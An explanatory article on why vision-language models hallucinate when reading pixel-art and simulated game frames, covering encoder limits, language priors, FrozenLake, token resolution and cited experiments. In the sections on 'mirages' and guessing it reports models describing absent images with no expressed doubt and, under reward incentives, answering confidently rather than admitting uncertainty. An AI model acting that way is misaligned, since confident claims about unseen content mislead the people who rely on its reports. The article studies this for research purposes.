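# Hallucination and misleading advice from vision-language models in pixel art and synthetic environments

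## Background: what vision-language models are trained on and how they come to choose actions

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train these models mostly on photographs and other pictures from the web. People also use them to choose actions in settings where software draws every image, such as old video games, grid puzzles and simulators. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision* (2025), Merler, Bonetta and Magnini warned that VLMs hallucinate (roughly, describe things the image does not show) and "may offer inaccurate or misleading guidance". They expected this especially in domains far from the training images, "such as synthetic environments or pixel art" (pictures built from visible squares of colour). This warning was an assumption behind the design of their system,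 and they ran no experiment comparing pixel art with photographs.

It also describes a chain of causes in which the images are unfamiliar, so the model misreads them, so it gives bad advice. Any of these links could be weaker than it sounds, and checking them requires some vocabulary from computer vision and reinforcement learning.

### The parts of a VLM and its training

Most VLMs with a published design have the same three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector, usually a small neural network, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors, called visual tokens, instead of pixels, and processes them in one sequence with the words of the prompt, as if all of it were text. In the notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier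 Scales* (2026), the encoder maps an image $x$ to patch vectors $V = E(x)$, and the connector maps these to visual tokens $Z = P(V)$. How much of the image one visual token covers depends on the design. For example, the connector of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an open model, merges four neighbouring patches into one token.

The parts are first trained separately. The language model has usually been trained on text alone. The encoder often comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text and released in 2021. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual way of joining them. Developers first adjust only the connector, using images with accompanying text, and leave the language model frozen. They then train the model to follow instructions and answer questions about images, a stage called visual instruction tuning.

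Throughout, the model learns by predicting text. For image-caption pairs, *LatentLens* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, which is in essence

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{img}})$$

where $y_t$ is the next piece of the caption, $y_{<t}$ is the caption so far and $x_{\text{img}}$ is the image. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the words that the real caption contains. It has no term for actions. A VLM trained only this way has practised describing pictures, and web captions seldom go into the kind of detail a game needs, such as which of 64 squares is safe to step on.

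### Choosing actions: the FrozenLake example

Merler and colleagues tested their system on FrozenLake, a tiny game from Gymnasium, a software library of environments for training agents. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* page gives the rules. In the 8 by 8 version, the player starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom right. Ten of the 64 cells on the standard map are holes. The player can move left, down, right or up. An episode, or one play of the game, ends when the player falls into a hole, reaches the goal or has made 200 moves. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else, including a fall, earns 0. One of the shortest safe routes takes fourteen moves, seven right along the top edge and then seven down the right-hand side.

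By default the ice is slippery, so the player moves in the chosen direction only one time in three. Merler and colleagues turned off the slipping and used the same map in every episode, which makes the game about as easy as it can be.

The standard terms map onto this directly. The *state* is the situation the game is in, here the player's position. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error: the agent acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more. Formally it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

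$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less. Merler and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. The fourteen-move route is then worth $0.99^{13}$, about 0.88, and a forty-move detour about 0.68. Since a fall earns the same zero as a safe step, an agent that has never reached the goal has no rewards to learn from at all.

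Two common training methods are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and behavioural cloning. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Merler and colleagues used, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and limits how much each update can change the policy. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded play, without using rewards. It is one way to make a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a VLM trained further to output control commands.

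In Gymnasium's own version of FrozenLake, the agent receives its position as a single number. Merler and colleagues supplied a picture instead, which the agent can misread. The picture also shows which of four directions the player faces, so 64 positions can produce 256 images, even though the direction has no effect on the game.

A VLM can have two roles in such a game. In the simpler one, it is the policy. A harness, the software around the model, sends it the current frame and the goal, extracts the action from its reply and executes it. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs in roughly this way in *GameBoyWorlds*, using 500 short tasks from ten Game Boy games, with one button press per step.

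The VLM's other role is to advise a separate, much smaller network that learns the game by reinforcement learning. In the system of Merler and colleagues, the learner queries the VLM only when its own policy is close to undecided, and the harness then executes the suggested action as if the learner had chosen it. When the VLM is itself the policy, a misread frame leads straight to a wrong move, and the same frame may well produce the same error next time. A learner that gets bad advice can in principle recover, because rewards will eventually discourage the bad action, but it can also absorb the advice and keep repeating the mistake. Merler and colleagues relied on recovery, and their learner did master the game with an adviser that never reached the goal when it played alone.

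### Four ways a game frame can be unfamiliar

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines test data as in-distribution when the joint probability $P(X, Y)$ of the input $X$ and the correct output $Y$ is the same as in training, and as out-of-distribution when it is not. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the correct output for any given input stays the same. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines *semantic shift* as a shift in which the test categories never occurred in training.

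These definitions come from image classification, where the only task is to name what is in the picture, and they don't cover every way a game frame can be unfamiliar.

The drawing style may be unusual. Any VLM's training data will include photographs of gift boxes, but the goal in FrozenLake is a gift box drawn as a small sprite. This is covariate shift, and there is decent evidence that it matters. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained versions of CLIP from scratch on 57 million images. A version trained only on natural images classified 17.8% of drawings, paintings and sketches correctly. Replacing 16 million of the natural images with such renditions raised that to 42.1% and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one percentage point.

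The objects may be new, which is closer to semantic shift. Some game creatures exist nowhere else, and in FrozenLake a patch of bright blue means a hole. Merler and colleagues addressed this by telling the VLM in the prompt that the image was pixel art and listing what each kind of cell looked like.

Unfamiliar rules are not visible in the image. Walking beside a hole in FrozenLake is risky only when the ice is slippery, but a frame can look exactly the same in both versions, so better image recognition would not help a model tell them apart.

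Finally, the task may be new to the model. Its training data could include thousands of captioned screenshots of a game but no examples of someone using a screenshot to choose which button to press next.

A frame from an obscure game can combine all four, which makes a failure rate hard to interpret on its own. The remedies also differ, since a sentence in the prompt can supply a missing rule but can't make a sprite look more like a photograph.

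### Why "out-of-distribution" is usually a guess

It is mostly unknown whether a particular game is outside a model's training data. Lin, Bai and colleagues point out that most leading VLMs are either closed or open only in their parameters, so outsiders cannot inspect the training data. They also argue that the boundary between what is inside and outside that data is ill-defined for models that learn from open-ended web text instead of a fixed list of categories. Their caution that distribution shift can trigger hallucinations but does not cause all of them applies directly to the 2025 warning.

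Public datasets give a rough idea of the mix. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted about 200 million web images from LAION using classifiers trained on hand-labelled examples. They estimated that 61% were natural images, 14% renditions and 25% ambiguous. "Mostly realistic images" is therefore a fair description of that collection, though it still holds well over ten million drawings and graphics. They counted images with fine-grained texture as natural, including high-quality computer renders, and images with flat or simplified textures as renditions. By that rule FrozenLake is a rendition and a photorealistic simulator is not, so the warning's two examples, synthetic environments and pixel art, may differ considerably in how closely they resemble the training data.

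Famous games are a special case because the web has so much material about them. *VideoGameBench* (2025), a test on games mainly from the 1990s, acknowledges that virtually every video game has guides and video walkthroughs online, which may end up in training data. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked what one representative model could identify from screenshots. It recognised four of the six games in one existing benchmark and all eighteen in two others, but none of the twelve games the researchers had built. It could describe the mechanics of every older game, but also of half the new ones, which it must have worked out from their appearance and general knowledge of games. Some of its success on the older games therefore probably came from the same source rather than from memory.

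Ashok and colleagues found a similar split in models' knowledge of how to progress through a game. Frontier models recalled the steps of Pokémon Red and Crystal almost perfectly, but recalled under 30% of the steps in two fan-made Pokémon games with new regions and mechanics. The test measured recall of facts, so it gives little evidence about whether the models could read the screen.

Exposure to a game in training does not guarantee useful memory of it either. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros in the right order. Only a few did moderately well, and scores on this task did not correspond to how well the models played.

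FrozenLake has the same problem. Merler and colleagues say that their VLM, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, had probably seen the game in training. If so, its failure to finish the game on its own is weak evidence that unfamiliar images cause such failures. "Out-of-distribution" is best treated as a matter of degree and, for most commercial models, as something inferred from their behavior.

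### What counts as a hallucination

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support, made as if the model had seen it there. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, use nearly this definition for a dataset of 20,000 annotated descriptions and answers. They count both inventions, where the model describes something that is not in the picture, and mischaracterisations, where it wrongly describes something that is. They do not count hedged wording such as "it looks like", and they judge only whether the output is correct, not whether it is complete.

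That last choice leaves out omission, the failure to mention something that is present. Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, call omission a hallucination as well, but they argue that omissions and fabrications have different causes. They found that a well-known method for reducing omissions produced more fabrications, which is a good practical reason to use separate words.

Mislocation, which is putting a correct object in the wrong place, is harder to separate from hallucination because it also contradicts the image. Both *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) and *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) list it as a type of hallucination. It deserves its own label because, although it is often a minor error in a photo caption, being off by one cell on a grid can end the game even if the model has named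 every object correctly.

On the standard FrozenLake map, a player in the third row and third column has a hole immediately to the right and safe snow below. A VLM that reports a hole below has hallucinated, and will probably steer the player away from the only move that leads closer to the goal. Failing to mention the hole on the right is an omission, and placing that hole one cell further along is a mislocation. The VLM might also describe the whole board correctly and still choose "right", which is a bad decision based on a correct reading. The omission, the mislocation and the bad decision can all end with the player falling into the hole on the right, so identifying which error occurred requires more than a record of the moves.

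## Why vision-language models describe things that are not in the image

When a VLM reports a hole where the frame shows snow, the error could have several causes. The encoder may have blurred the cell, or the language model may have made little use of a clear signal. The model's prior may have favored a hole there, or it may have guessed because its training rewarded guessing. An earlier wrong sentence in the same reply could also have led to this one. Several of these causes can act at once, and basic probability theory shows how they combine.

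### Prior odds and visual evidence

A language prior is what the model expects from text and context alone, before the image comes in. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine such an expectation with an image:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(\text{not } A \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid \text{not } A)}$$

Here $A$ is a statement such as "a key lies by the door" and $x$ is the image. The odds that $A$ is true after seeing $x$ equal the prior odds times the weight of the visual evidence, which is how many times more likely $x$ is if $A$ is true than if $A$ is false.

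Suppose a model has learned that locked doors in games usually have a key nearby, and its prior odds that a key is present are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The frame shows bare floor. If the visual evidence against the key is strong enough to divide the odds by 50, they fall to 9/50 and the probability drops to about 15%. If most of the visual signal is lost and the evidence divides the odds by only 1.5, they are still 6 to 1, or about 86%, and the model will probably describe a key that does not exist. With no image at all, the probability stays at 90%.

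This model illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers, and a neural network need not combine its inputs this neatly. It does show that either a weak signal or a strong expectation can produce the same false sentence, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which one caused the error.

### Detail that the encoder loses

The encoder can turn two pictures that differ in an important way into almost the same vector. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such pairs using CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The researchers kept pairs whose CLIP vectors were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction) but whose DINOv2 vectors clearly differed (below 0.6). They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both images,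 so random guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25% on the pairs.

The researchers sorted the confusing details into nine kinds. Larger CLIP-type encoders trained on more data did better on two of them, colour and the state of an object, but still did poorly on the other seven. Those seven include orientation, counting and relative position, which a grid game depends on.

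Two results suggest that the encoder's weaknesses carry over to the full model. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, open VLMs built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. Mixing DINOv2 features into a CLIP-based VLM improved its answers about visual detail, but the model followed instructions less well when the share of DINOv2 features was high.

However, the researchers chose the pairs because CLIP confused them, so the test can't show how often encoder loss causes errors on ordinary images. A similarity of 0.95 also does not prove that a detail is lost, because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ by a small, consistent amount that a suitable classifier could detect.

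### Detail that the language model leaves unused

Researchers can check for such leftover information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. If the probe can predict the correct answer from the vectors, they contain the information needed to answer. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four leading models of the time on seven very simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The models averaged 58.07% accuracy. Linear probes showed that vision encoders held enough information to solve the tasks, so the failure is in the language model's half of the system.

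A probe has an advantage over the VLM, though, because it is trained to find the specific information being tested. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *Hidden in plain sight*. In one of their tasks, the first image has one marked point, the second has four, and the goal is to find which of the four matches the first. They picked the point whose encoder vector was most similar to that of the reference point, which required no language model or task-specific training. They then tested a VLM built on the same frozen encoder.

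On pairs of images showing one scene in different light or from a different angle, the direct method scored 81.9% with DINOv2 as the encoder. The VLM scored 17.0% with the same encoder, below both the 25% expected from guessing and the 25.1% it scored with a blank image. The encoder's output usually contained the information needed to answer correctly, but the full model made no effective use of it.

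Fu and colleagues then traced the information through the model. The direct method still worked on vectors from the connector and from most layers of the language model, so those vectors still contained the detail. Trainable prompt vectors, tuned on 1,000 examples, helped only slightly, so bad prompt wording is an unlikely cause. They also trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, and in the matching tasks it then attended more to the marked points.

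According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), information useful for outlining objects builds up through the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply, so some detail may disappear late instead of going unused. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual features of three CLIP-based VLMs by limiting how much context each feature carried, and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss.

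The two explanations probably fit different cases. If the encoder gives two sprites practically the same vector, no later part of the model can tell them apart. Fu and colleagues saw something like this in the open model InternVL, where the full model could not make up for its encoder's poor performance on one task. Where the encoder did keep the detail, the language model was the main bottleneck in the open models they examined. How much detail the encoder keeps depends on resolution and drawing style.

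Many newer VLMs train the encoder together with the other parts instead of leaving it frozen, but Fu and colleagues found a similar drop in three that do this, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) masked images to highlight the regions that a model's deeper layers were already picking out as evidence. Accuracy rose in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training, so these models had located the evidence but underused it. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of closed models, so it remains unknown which part is at fault in them.

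### How expectation fills the gap

When a model gets only a weak visual signal, it still has to produce text, and the most likely text describes what usually appears in such a scene. Traditional tests don't show this very well. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) cites CHAIR (2018) and POPE (2023) as tests of whether models invent objects. CHAIR counts the objects in a caption that are absent from the image, and POPE uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. A good score on either doesn't prove that the model relied on the image, because the expected answer is often correct for ordinary photographs.

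Researchers therefore alter familiar pictures so that they no longer match expectation. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on pictures such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. The researchers first confirmed that the models could recognize the subjects, and all five answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, the models answered 17.05% of the counting questions correctly, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from prior expectation.

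Two later tests found the same kind of error. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and edited images in several domains, including counting. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of photorealistic images that differ in a single count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. People answered correctly for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones.

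| Test | Models | Correct on ordinary images | Correct on altered images | Expected but wrong answer on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.1% | 75.7% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Sixteen models (average) | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |

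The images and questions differ too much between these rows to show whether models have improved. Newer models still have the problem. In *CounterCount*, Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The models ran with reasoning off in this comparison, but turning it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points.

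The last column matters more than the drop in accuracy. In *CounterCount*, 77% of the wrong answers were the usual count. If the models were just bad at counting, their wrong answers would be spread over different numbers.

Yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues also asked questions of the form "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and accuracy fell from 100% on the original images to 25.11% on the altered ones. The correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered images. Alzahrani and colleagues left out such questions because VLMs generally tend to answer "yes", which would produce the same pattern without any knowledge of animals.

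Priors are stronger for some images than for others. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 did better on altered industrial images (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual count for 73% of the altered insects and other bugs but for only 9% of the altered houses. They were also much worse at noticing removals than additions, giving the usual count 64–67% of the time after a removal and 22–36% of the time after an addition. If this carries over to games, a model may keep reporting a key after the player has picked it up.

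The picture itself seems to trigger much of this. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, almost nothing changed. Blurring everything except the parts to count, which made the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy much more, from 17% to 38%, by removing the background. The name "language prior" is therefore slightly misleading, because the expectation may come from text, but recognising the subject is often enough to trigger it. Alzahrani and colleagues also looked inside some of the open models and found that the activations partly contained the evidence for the right count, and that the models attended less to the relevant parts when they gave the usual answer.

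Some of the images Vo and colleagues used resemble game frames. They wrote code to draw boards for chess, Go, Sudoku and xiangqi (Chinese chess) with one row or column too many or too few, and the models counted the rows and columns correctly 2.26% of the time. They also invented a kind of grid that did not exist on the web, with dots or tally marks in a regular pattern except in one odd cell. Models counted the contents of that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

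The prior in that last test came from the rest of the image, since it cannot have come from a memory of the subject. Tile-based games look much like that image, with long stretches of repeated tiles and an occasional different one that the player has to notice.

Expectations about rules can cause mistakes even when the model reads the board correctly. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) tested fourteen VLMs on finished boards from four games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and asked who had won or lost. The prompt gave either the usual rule or its reverse, under which three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe, for example. Average accuracy was 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

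Alam then replaced the words "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless labels KAP and POM, and the scores became 65.4% and 63.1%. The models could apply the reversed rule reasonably well without the familiar words. Replacing the picture with a board drawn in text characters left a gap of more than ten points, so better image recognition would not fix this error. GPT-5.2 did better than the older GPT-4.1 under the reversed rules (76.4% against 63.2%) but still scored 11.6 points lower than it did under the usual rules.

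### Answers about images that are not there

Without an image, a model has only its prior expectations to draw on. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching the images, such as which type of fracture was visible in an X-ray. On average, the models described details of the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages.

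In the same study, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average across six established benchmarks when the images or videos were removed. Part of this is luck, since many of the questions are multiple choice. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 questions (48%) right without images, compared with 76% with them. Guessing among four options would have earned 25%. The model was therefore using real clues in the text, but saying that it kept 63% of its accuracy overstates their effect, because that figure includes lucky guesses.

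Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model works out the answer from the wording of the question without using visual information. In the other, it internally represents visual content that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. To look for traces of mirages when an image is present, they compared each model's answers with and without the image and labelled an answer a mirage if the two were nearly identical. They then trained probes to recognise mirages from the model's internal activations.

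On a set of radiology questions, a probe that examined one response at a time was right 72–75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A probe that compared two matched responses was right about 96–97% of the time. No such signal appeared in the encoder or the connector, so the difference between these answers arises inside the language model. The signal was weaker on benchmarks where the text reveals more about the answer. This fits the idea of two kinds of hallucination, which Ben-Levi and colleagues present as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test.

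Agents can also encounter missing images outside the laboratory. If a harness fails to attach the current frame, the model may describe a plausible one and choose a move.

### Why a model guesses instead of admitting that it can't tell

So far the question has been what a model comes to expect. Training also affects what it does with an uncertain expectation. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I cannot tell". A guess that has a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

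$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most training and evaluation of language models in general rewards a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. If a wrong answer instead lost 3 points, a right answer earned 1 and an admission of uncertainty earned 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

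VLM training can create the same incentive. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models tuned by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. In their own training runs, which followed a common recipe, a properly formatted answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong. A properly formatted "I cannot tell" would have earned no more than a wrong answer. As training went on, the models concentrated their probability on fewer options and so became more certain of whatever they chose.

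Incentives don't explain everything. Zhao and colleagues gave five open models an "I'm not sure" option and told them to choose it when in doubt. On ordinary questions, the models chose it between 0.6% and 8.1% of the time on average. When the prompt contained misleading text, adding the option tended to lower accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the models were actively misled and not just unsure. A model that is confident in a wrong answer won't choose "I'm not sure", so a better scoring rule would help only if the model's confidence also became more accurate.

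Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro questions with the images removed. In 23 of the 30 subject areas, the model was less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. If mirages were only guesses made to score points, the two conditions should have given similar results. They suggest that a question which presupposes an image puts the model into a different mode, in which it behaves as though it had the image and uses cues that it does not use when it is told to guess.

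### How one false statement leads to others

A VLM writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the image and on the tokens already written, which appear as the conditioning on $y_{<t}$ in the training loss for captions. Once the model has mistakenly written "there is a key by the door", it is continuing a text in which the key exists, so "I should pick up the key" becomes a natural next sentence. This is usually called snowballing.

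In the odds example, strong visual evidence had cut the belief in the key to 15%. If the model treats its own earlier sentence as evidence of strength 10 for the key, the odds rise from 0.18 to 1.8 and the belief rises to about 64%. The sentence adds no information about the room, so its correct strength is 1.

Zhao and colleagues tested how strongly such text affects answers to simple questions, such as those about counting and spatial relations. For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random. They then either put a caption supporting it before the question, or wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning with the false statement included and let the model continue. Both methods substantially reduced accuracy in five open models, all tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

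The false reasoning made two of the five models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, confidently wrong. It pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero but changed their overall uncertainty only moderately. Adding a few words of doubt, such as "but I think", restored much of the lost probability, so the models evidently still had access to the right answer but were following the text instead.

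OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better and often detected that the caption contradicted the picture. They also made a subtler mistake by reinterpreting the image to match the text. In one case, a model described a cooler as a "bucket" to agree with a misleading caption.

The researchers supplied the false statements, so this experiment shows what happens after an error, not how often models make the first one. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of true and false captions and true and false openings to its reasoning. It learned to resist false captions almost completely but improved less against false reasoning. They speculate that models treat a caption as background they can ignore but are strongly conditioned to continue reasoning that has already begun, even if it is misleading. An agent that saves its conclusions and rereads them on later moves can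 carry such an error well beyond a single reply.

The reasoning carried this risk and often brought little benefit. Zhao and colleagues also had the five models answer without reasoning, and accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 combinations of model and test.

However, a false description does not always produce a wrong answer. After a misleading start, a model's reasoning sometimes supported the wrong option throughout, but its final answer was correct. The models least affected by the false text were also the most likely to give answers that contradicted their reasoning, even on ordinary questions.

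## How a pixel-art or rendered frame is turned into model input

A frame from an Atari game is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the objects that matter most in play are often a few pixels across. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the paddle measures 16 by 4 pixels. Several image-processing steps determine how much of the paddle's detail reaches the language model.

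### From pixels to visual tokens

The harness can resize a frame before sending it. The model's own image processor may then resize it again, because the picture has to divide evenly into tokens and stay within a minimum and a maximum number of pixels. The encoder cuts the result into square patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels contains 768 numbers, which the encoder turns into a vector:

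$$v_i = W p_i + e_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the list of numbers in patch $i$, $W$ is a matrix learned in training, and $e_i$ marks the patch's position. The vectors then pass through many layers that combine information across patches, so each final vector also reflects the patches around it. The connector usually merges each group of neighbouring vectors, often a two-by-two block, into one visual token.

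The size of a token varies between models. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM from Alibaba, to play Pac-Man. Each maze cell was 16 pixels wide, and they doubled the width and height of the screenshots so that one cell would fill one visual token. A token in this setup therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is consistent with 16-pixel patches merged two by two. The largest maze had 25 rows and 21 columns. Its enlarged screenshot measured 672 by 800 pixels, the maximum they allowed, and gave 525 tokens, one per cell.

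With tokens of this size, an Atari frame at its original resolution is 5 tokens wide and about 6.6 high, so it yields at most about 35 tokens. An 8-by-8-pixel sprite, which has the same area as the Breakout paddle, fills about 6% of one 1,024-pixel token. The rest of the token covers background or other objects.

If the harness enlarges the frame four times in each direction, the image measures 640 by 840 pixels and yields about 520 tokens. The sprite is then 32 by 32 pixels, the area one token covers. Frames from modern 3D games and simulators go through the same steps but are usually much larger to begin with, so the processor may shrink them and leave distant objects with too few pixels.

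### Why enlargement helps

Enlarging a picture adds no information. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the usual way to display pixel art, copies each pixel into a block of identical pixels, so keeping one pixel per block recovers the original. Bilinear and bicubic scaling smooth the edges by blending neighbouring pixels, but they also calculate the new pixels only from the original ones.

Enlarging the frame reduces how much each token has to describe. At the original size, a single token may cover a ball, part of a wall and two digits of the score. The vector probably has room for all of this, but training on web captions did little to make the encoder keep a detail four pixels high. *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?* (2024) tested this directly by fine-tuning a VLM to report the colour at any given point of an image. With the original CLIP encoder left unchanged, the model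 could reconstruct only a blurry version of the picture, but training the encoder too improved the result greatly. An encoder of this kind is more likely to preserve an object that fills a whole token, because the object is no longer a fine detail.

Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, measured the effect of frame size on three Atari games. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to list every visible object with its coordinates, and compared the lists with the true positions, which they read from the game's memory. (They also had models play the games with such lists.) Their score was F1, which penalises both missed and invented objects:

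$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ is the number of false detections, and $FN$ is the number of missed objects. A model that detects five of ten objects and also reports five that aren't there scores 0.5. Each figure below comes from 100 frames.

| Game | 160 × 210 (original) | 640 × 840 | 720 × 720 | 1280 × 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
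| Breakout | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Space Invaders | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

These rows average 0.31, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68. The paper reports averages of 0.33 and 0.71 for the first two sizes, which do not match its per-game results.

Enlarging the frame fourfold, to 640 by 840, roughly doubled the score in every game. Increasing it to 1280 by 720, which has 71% more pixels, added only another 0.03 to 0.06. The square frame scored slightly higher than the 640 by 840 frame, even though it has fewer pixels and distorts the picture, so correct proportions seem to matter little here.

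The absolute scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary play, because the researchers deliberately included hard frames, such as those with the ball near a corner. They also used only bilinear scaling, so the test can't show whether crisper nearest-neighbour scaling would work better. Some of the gain may have come from a greater tolerance for errors in the reported coordinates rather than from better perception. If a detection has to overlap the true position to count, a one-pixel error matters much more for a paddle four pixels high than for the same paddle at sixteen.

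The token arithmetic for Qwen3.5 can't be applied directly to Claude, whose token size may differ. Enlarging a frame also stops helping at the processor's limit. Under the maximum Wang and colleagues set, a 1280 by 720 frame would shrink to about three quarters of its width and height before encoding. Models can also read large frames poorly. At 1280 by 720, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had average F1 scores of 0.19 and 0.12, both lower than Claude's at the original size.

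### When a cell straddles several tokens

A sprite the size of a token fits in a single token only if it lines up with the token grid. If it is shifted by half its width both horizontally and vertically, four tokens each contain a quarter of it, and the other three quarters of each token show something else. To identify the sprite, the model has to combine the four parts and ignore what surrounds them.

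A small change of scale can misalign a whole board with the token grid. Suppose a harness draws the 8 by 8 FrozenLake map at 512 by 512 pixels. Each cell is 64 pixels wide and covers exactly four tokens. If the harness shrinks the picture to 448 by 448, the cells are 56 pixels wide, and six of the seven vertical lines between columns fall inside a token.

*Grid2Matrix* (2026) provides evidence that the position of cells relative to patches matters. The researchers divided 512 by 512 pixel images into varying numbers of coloured cells and trained probes to recover the colours from the output of frozen encoders with 16-pixel patches. Denser grids were generally harder, but grids of nearly the same density could differ substantially depending on how their cells fell on the patches. The probes recovered cells inside a single patch more accurately than cells split between patches. A perfectly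 regular fit wasn't always best. In a 64 by 64 grid, every cell is 8 pixels wide and touches the edge of a patch. Slightly different grids leave some cells inside a patch without touching its edge, and those cells were easier to recover.

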